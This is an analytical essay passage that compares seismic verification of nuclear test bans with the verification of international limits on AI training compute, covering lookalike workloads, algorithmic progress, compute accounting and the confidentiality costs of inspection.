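Test-ban seismologists, however, have always had to keep up with the mining industry's habits as well as rely on physics. They can screen out most mine blasts because miners, for commercial reasons, fire many small charges in quick succession. If mining companies switched to single deep charges, seismologists would have more trouble telling the blasts from nuclear tests, although the physics would be the same.

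In test-ban monitoring, a change in mining practice affects only the harmless events. It would produce more false alarms, which analysts would notice and investigate. But a change in AI training methods could make a detector miss more violations, and nobody would notice without testing it on the new methods. A detector that worked well in 2026 could stop working at a date its owners cannot predict.

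Re-running declared work partly avoids this problem, but it requires far more access than a seismic station needs.

### Lawful work that resembles a violation

Daley points out that a cluster of AI chips can serve permitted research, commercial products, intelligence analysis and military programmes. He borrows a comparison between missile silos and fermenters from the political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe. A silo is large, fixed and fairly easy to recognise, while a fermenter may produce beer, vaccines or biological weapons, and the factory around it may hold trade secrets unrelated to weapons. Daley places AI between the two, since a large cluster is a conspicuous industrial site but its purpose depends on what it is running.

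Reinforcement learning makes training even harder to distinguish from inference, because generating the model's practice attempts is itself inference and can take up most of the computation. For much of such a run, the chips do the same kind of work as chips used to serve customers.

The legal category is also unclear. Some models give better answers when they use more computation on a question. This can add capabilities without a new training run, as Daley notes, so even a perfect detector of training would miss the change.

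Nuclear monitors also have to deal with lookalikes. A 1993 experiment in Nevada showed that seismologists may be unable to tell a single deep chemical explosion from a nuclear one. But large explosions of that kind are rare, so analysts can examine each one individually. Inference, which can resemble training, goes on in data centres all day, and no inspectorate could examine every instance that way.

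If enough radioactive gas escapes from an explosion, it can prove that the explosion was nuclear and therefore a violation of the test ban. The closest equivalent for AI is re-running declared work, but a successful re-run shows only that a particular piece of work was what the operator said it was. Inspectors must still account for everything else to rule out violations.

Staff at the site might provide more direct evidence. An engineer on a secret reinforcement learning project knows that it is not customer service, even if the two have similar power readings. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* proposes six largely independent layers of verification, three of which rely on people: whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. Governments could start using these with relatively little preparation. Their effectiveness is unclear, because it depends on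 how many people take part in a violation, how loyal they are and how well they lie. It would also be very hard to measure. Researchers can plant a few seconds of training on a chip, but they cannot easily stage a realistic conspiracy and count how often somebody reports it.

### A fixed limit and improving methods

A one-kiloton explosion releases as much energy today as it did in 1958. A FLOP is also a fixed unit, but a limit on FLOP is meant to limit what models can do, and developers keep finding ways to get the same abilities from less computation. Scher and Thiergart list this algorithmic progress among the core difficulties of verifying an AI agreement.

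Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues estimated its speed in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024). They found that the computation needed to reach a fixed level of performance had halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of roughly 5 to 14 months. If *C*₀ is the computation needed today and *h* the halving time, the computation needed after a time *t* is

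*C* = *C*₀ × 2^(−*t*/*h*).

The table applies this to a model that takes 10²⁴ FLOP today, the ceiling in the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues.

| Halving time | FLOP needed after five years | Time on eight H100 chips |
|---|---|---|
| 14 months | 5 × 10²² | 10 weeks |
| 8 months | 6 × 10²¹ | 8 days |
| 5 months | 2 × 10²⁰ | 8 hours |

In the middle row, a model whose training would break the limit today could be trained five years later with less than a hundredth of the permitted computation. That amount is below 10²² FLOP, where the draft agreement's restrictions begin.

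These figures are a rough guide. The estimate stops in 2023 and measures how well models predict text, not how well they carry out dangerous tasks. Extending it for five years also assumes that research would continue at the same pace under a ban, but a ban might slow research by preventing the large experiments that show which ideas work.

Governments could respond by lowering the ceiling. Baker suggests that a threshold should ideally move with efficiency, so that it still covers high-risk development. But a lower ceiling would make detection harder. At the halving time of eight months, inspectors would eventually have to find a run that eight chips could finish in about a week, and eight chips can be housed in far more places than 10,000 chips can. Inspectors would also have to validate their detectors again for the smaller runs.

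Changing a limit can take years if every government has to ratify the change. The IAEA adopted some improvements to its inspections in the 1990s by majority vote, according to Baker. Others needed approval from national legislatures, took years longer and still apply in fewer countries. A FLOP limit that only a new treaty could lower would probably go out of date.

A large run may still be a useful warning sign even if the ceiling no longer corresponds to a fixed level of danger. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* reports that the computation used to train the most advanced models roughly doubled every six months over the past decade. Although better methods reduced the computation needed to reach a given capability, developers used more computation to train stronger models. Someone trying to build the most capable model would therefore probably still want a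 very large run. Daley defends training computation on similar grounds, as a feasible indicator for the near future but not a permanent measure of capability.

### An instant compared with months of work

An explosion happens at one place and one moment, so analysts can locate it from a few arrival times. A training run can last months, and developers can divide it between sites. Scher and Thiergart expect large runs to take place in a few big data centres while they are legal, but think violators of a ban would probably spread them out. Inspectors might therefore have to monitor even relatively small data centres. If the parts of a run belonged to different companies or were in different countries, inspectors would also have to work out that they formed one run and add up the total.

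The length of a run also affects how thorough the checks must be. Scher and Thiergart describe "compute accounting", in which an operator shows that too little unverified chip time remains for a violation. If a site has *N* chips that each perform *r* operations per second, and the limit is *L*, the largest share of the site's capacity that can safely remain unverified over a period *t* is

*u* = *L* / (*N* × *r* × *t*).

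For 10,000 H100 chips and a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP, *u* is about 3.7 per cent over a month but only 0.3 per cent over a year. An operator who can account for 99 per cent of the chips' time would pass for the month and fail for the year, because the unaccounted time accumulates. By contrast, a seismic network's ability to detect a one-kiloton explosion doesn't depend on how long it has been watching.

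A long run does give inspectors more opportunities. Suppose a detector has only a 5 per cent chance of noticing a secret run on any given day. If each day is an independent chance, it will notice a ten-week run with a probability of

1 − 0.95⁷⁰ ≈ 97 per cent.

This calculation's weak point is its assumption that successive chances to detect a run are independent. A detector that misses a run on Monday because it has never encountered the training method will probably miss it on Tuesday for the same reason.

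A seismic station can record a nuclear test only after it has happened, but inspectors might catch a training run before it is finished, which makes speed more important. Daley points out that if inspectors discover a run only after the model has been trained and copied, the discovery still gives them information but comes too late to serve as a warning. Anyone validating an AI monitor would therefore need to measure how quickly it raises an alarm, as well as how often.

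### Evidence that needs the host's consent

Seismic waves cross borders, so other countries can detect a nuclear test without the testing country's permission. Panda and McKeon describe the IMS as an entirely remote form of verification, and contrast it with the intrusive inspections under the 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which banned a class of American and Soviet missiles. AI verification would be closer to the INF inspections, because the most informative measurements come from inside or right next to a data centre.

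Remote evidence can also leave room for doubt. Panda recalls that American aircraft collected radioactive debris after the first Soviet nuclear test in August 1949, but analysts disagreed about whether it came from a weapon or a man-made accident. President Truman apparently remained sceptical well after 1949. Still, the United States could collect the debris without Soviet permission, and a government that suspects a secret training run abroad may have nothing comparable to collect.

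Daley's main argument is that a host could give away sensitive information by cooperating. He imagines an agreement under which the United States and China must declare any training run above a certain size in advance and let monitors observe it. To check a run, monitors might need to know how many chips there are, how they are connected, how heavily the operator uses them, and what passes between them. The same information could show how quickly a country can mobilise its computing power, where its bottlenecks are, and which sites are used for national security work.

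More powerful analysis would not necessarily help. A series of bare confirmations that a laboratory had complied could reveal the rhythm of its experiments, especially when a rival combined them with satellite images, hiring records and electricity use. The rival could also store the data and analyse it again years later with better tools. Daley describes how this could turn into a cycle:

- A state fears that monitoring will expose its secrets, so it restricts the data it provides.
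- With less data, the other side is less certain that the state is complying.
- Domestic opponents of the agreement use the uncertainty to demand stricter verification.
- Stricter verification requires more access, which makes the fear of spying worse.

Daley writes that "a technically stronger monitor can therefore narrow the space for agreement." Calibration could be the most sensitive stage, because inspectors may have to read the operator's code to build a baseline. Kazakhstan had to reveal much less when it helped calibrate the seismic network, because it mainly had to let others record explosions whose time, place and size were meant to be public.

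Daley bases the argument on theories of arms control and on nuclear history, since no AI agreement exists to test it against. But nuclear history also contains evidence against it. Baker reports that nearly all countries have told the IAEA where their nuclear energy facilities are, and that the United States and the Soviet Union even told each other the locations of nuclear weapon bases. During inspections under the New START treaty, the host country opened the front of a missile but kept a soft cover over the contents, so that inspectors could count the warheads without learning their design. In 1998 the IAEA said it had handled a very large amount of confidential information since 1970 without a substantiated leak.

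In each of these cases, a physical barrier or a rule separated the fact that inspectors needed from the secrets around it. Daley calls this property "filterability" and wants designers to build it into AI monitoring from the start, so that the inspected state can check what inspectors collected, kept and passed on. In his view, no one has yet proven that this can work for advanced AI against a hostile state. Recent research has measured and reduced leakage in six narrowly defined verification tasks, but these are far from a complete system.

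A missile cover can protect secrets because inspectors only have to count. They would need to know much more about a training run than how many chips it uses. The UN Scientific Advisory Board suggests several ways to protect secrets, including chips that run code both sides have approved without showing either side the other's data. But it doubts that this protection would hold against every government. Data centres that both sides build and guard together might protect secrets better, but they would require new construction.

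### Three inspections or seven

Even with good measurements, somebody has to decide how much uncertainty to tolerate. In Daley's example from 1963, the United States asked for seven inspections a year and the Soviet Union offered three, and both numbers were political judgements about that question.

An invented example shows what a calculation could and couldn't have contributed. Suppose there are 100 unexplained seismic events in a year, inspectors choose sites at random, and they always recognise a test when they visit one.

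| Secret tests among the 100 events | Chance of finding at least one with three inspections | With seven inspections |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3% | 7% |
| 5 | 14% | 31% |

Seven inspections give a 31 per cent chance of exposure, compared with 14 per cent for three. But the table doesn't show whether a 31 per cent chance is enough to deter a government, or whether the improvement justifies four more visits by possible spies. Real inspectors would also use other intelligence to choose sites, which would raise the chances by an amount that is hard to calculate.

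The two sides also disagreed about other issues, including how inspections would work, and the negotiations for a complete ban failed. The treaty they signed later that year banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water, but not underground tests, the only kind that required intrusive inspections. Their failure to agree on how much doubt to accept therefore affected what the treaty banned, and both countries kept testing underground for decades.

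Daley also draws on Nancy Gallagher's history of nuclear verification, which describes how politicians used technical uncertainty. Setting off a bomb in a large underground cavity weakens its seismic signal. The practical effect depended on geology, construction and the other traces a tester would leave. Opponents of a test ban emphasised the assumptions most favourable to a cheater and treated any remaining possibility of evasion as disqualifying. Supporters emphasised how difficult such a test would be and what would happen to a government that was caught.

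Daley expects the same argument about AI. Governments would have to decide what size of secret training run monitors must be able to detect, how reliably and how soon, and when better training methods had made the limit obsolete. Some objections would expose real faults, while others would be attempts to kill an agreement by setting impossible engineering requirements.

To make the two easier to tell apart, he proposes testing monitors against threats the parties agree on in advance. The testers would disclose their funding, have others repeat their work and publish confidence intervals. A trusted panel could keep sensitive methods secret and release only its conclusions and their uncertainty.

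Published error rates would limit what each side could plausibly claim, though they would not end the political dispute. In the 1980s, knowing the true yields of a few Soviet tests would have made it much harder to argue over the size of the bias correction. The available evidence on AI detectors comes from at most eight chips, so both supporters and opponents of an agreement can still assume almost anything about how the detectors would perform at full scale.

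### Less time and fewer records

The Group of Scientific Experts spent two decades developing and testing ideas that negotiators later used for the test ban's verification system. Daley treats this as evidence that rivals can do joint technical work before they reach a political agreement. He also calls the group an imperfect model, because it worked within an established arms control system and had far more time than AI specialists can expect.

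The slow pace did little damage in seismology because the knowledge lasted. A travel-time correction or a recording of a nuclear test was still useful twenty years later. The comparable archive for AI is small, mostly private and likely to become outdated within a few years, so slow progress does more damage. At the halving time of eight months, the computation needed for a given ability would fall eightfold during even a two-year project to build a monitor.

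Two years is also an optimistic schedule. The UN Scientific Advisory Board found that the most optimistic experts expect to produce verification hardware that would work between rival states at scale within two years, for tens of millions of dollars, while the most pessimistic think it is impossible. Scher and Thiergart judged in 2024 that the vast majority of the approaches they reviewed would need years of research before use.

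They also offer the most practical answer, that access can often replace technology. Inspectors could start visiting data centres, counting chips and installing cameras without waiting for new hardware, if governments let them in. Daley suggests short test cycles that researchers can revise quickly, perhaps beginning with separate national or unofficial exercises.

### What inspectors can count

In some respects, AI should be easier to monitor than nuclear testing. The test-ban network detects explosions and does not track the ingredients of a test, and a state that already has nuclear weapons needs only one of them and a suitable underground site. A very large training run requires thousands of specialised chips and the electricity and cooling to run them.

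The UN Scientific Advisory Board gives several reasons to focus on computing hardware. Large clusters are physically conspicuous. Governments can restrict access to chips much more easily than access to data and algorithms, which are easy to copy. Inspectors can measure computing power in agreed units. One company, TSMC of Taiwan, makes about 90 per cent of the most advanced AI chips, so an inspectorate could try to follow chips from the factory to the data centre.

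Baker estimates that inspecting AI chips would cost about as much as, or less than, the inspections that states already accept for civilian nuclear programmes. This rough estimate covers only the inspections and the disruption they cause. It assumes that the rules apply only to large-scale development in data centres and that developers cannot evade them by using consumer chips. Building verification features into chips would cost extra.

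A reliable count of advanced chips would solve part of the detection problem. If inspectors knew where every chip was, they could calculate the most computation each site could have done and ignore sites too small to contribute to a violation. Seismic monitoring has no such upper bound and has to detect explosions anywhere.

But a chip count gives only the maximum amount of computing a site could do. It is almost no evidence of whether a site with enough chips to exceed the draft agreement's ceiling has done so. Inspectors would still need a way to establish what the chips were doing, which is difficult because other workloads can resemble training and training methods change.

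A count is also only as accurate as the declarations behind it. In Iraq, IAEA inspectors missed a secret weapons programme that operated in buildings next to the declared ones. Chips are smaller than nuclear facilities and don't give off the radiation that helps inspectors track uranium and plutonium. But a hidden cluster large enough to matter needs a lot of power, which could help inspectors find it.

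Most of the chips belong to companies. Panda notes that states have always monopolised the nuclear material in weapons programmes, whereas private firms develop, make and distribute computing power. This strengthens the argument that domestic rules should come first. Before Washington could give Beijing a complete list of its large data centres and what they do, it would need the legal power to make American companies report that information and let inspectors check it.
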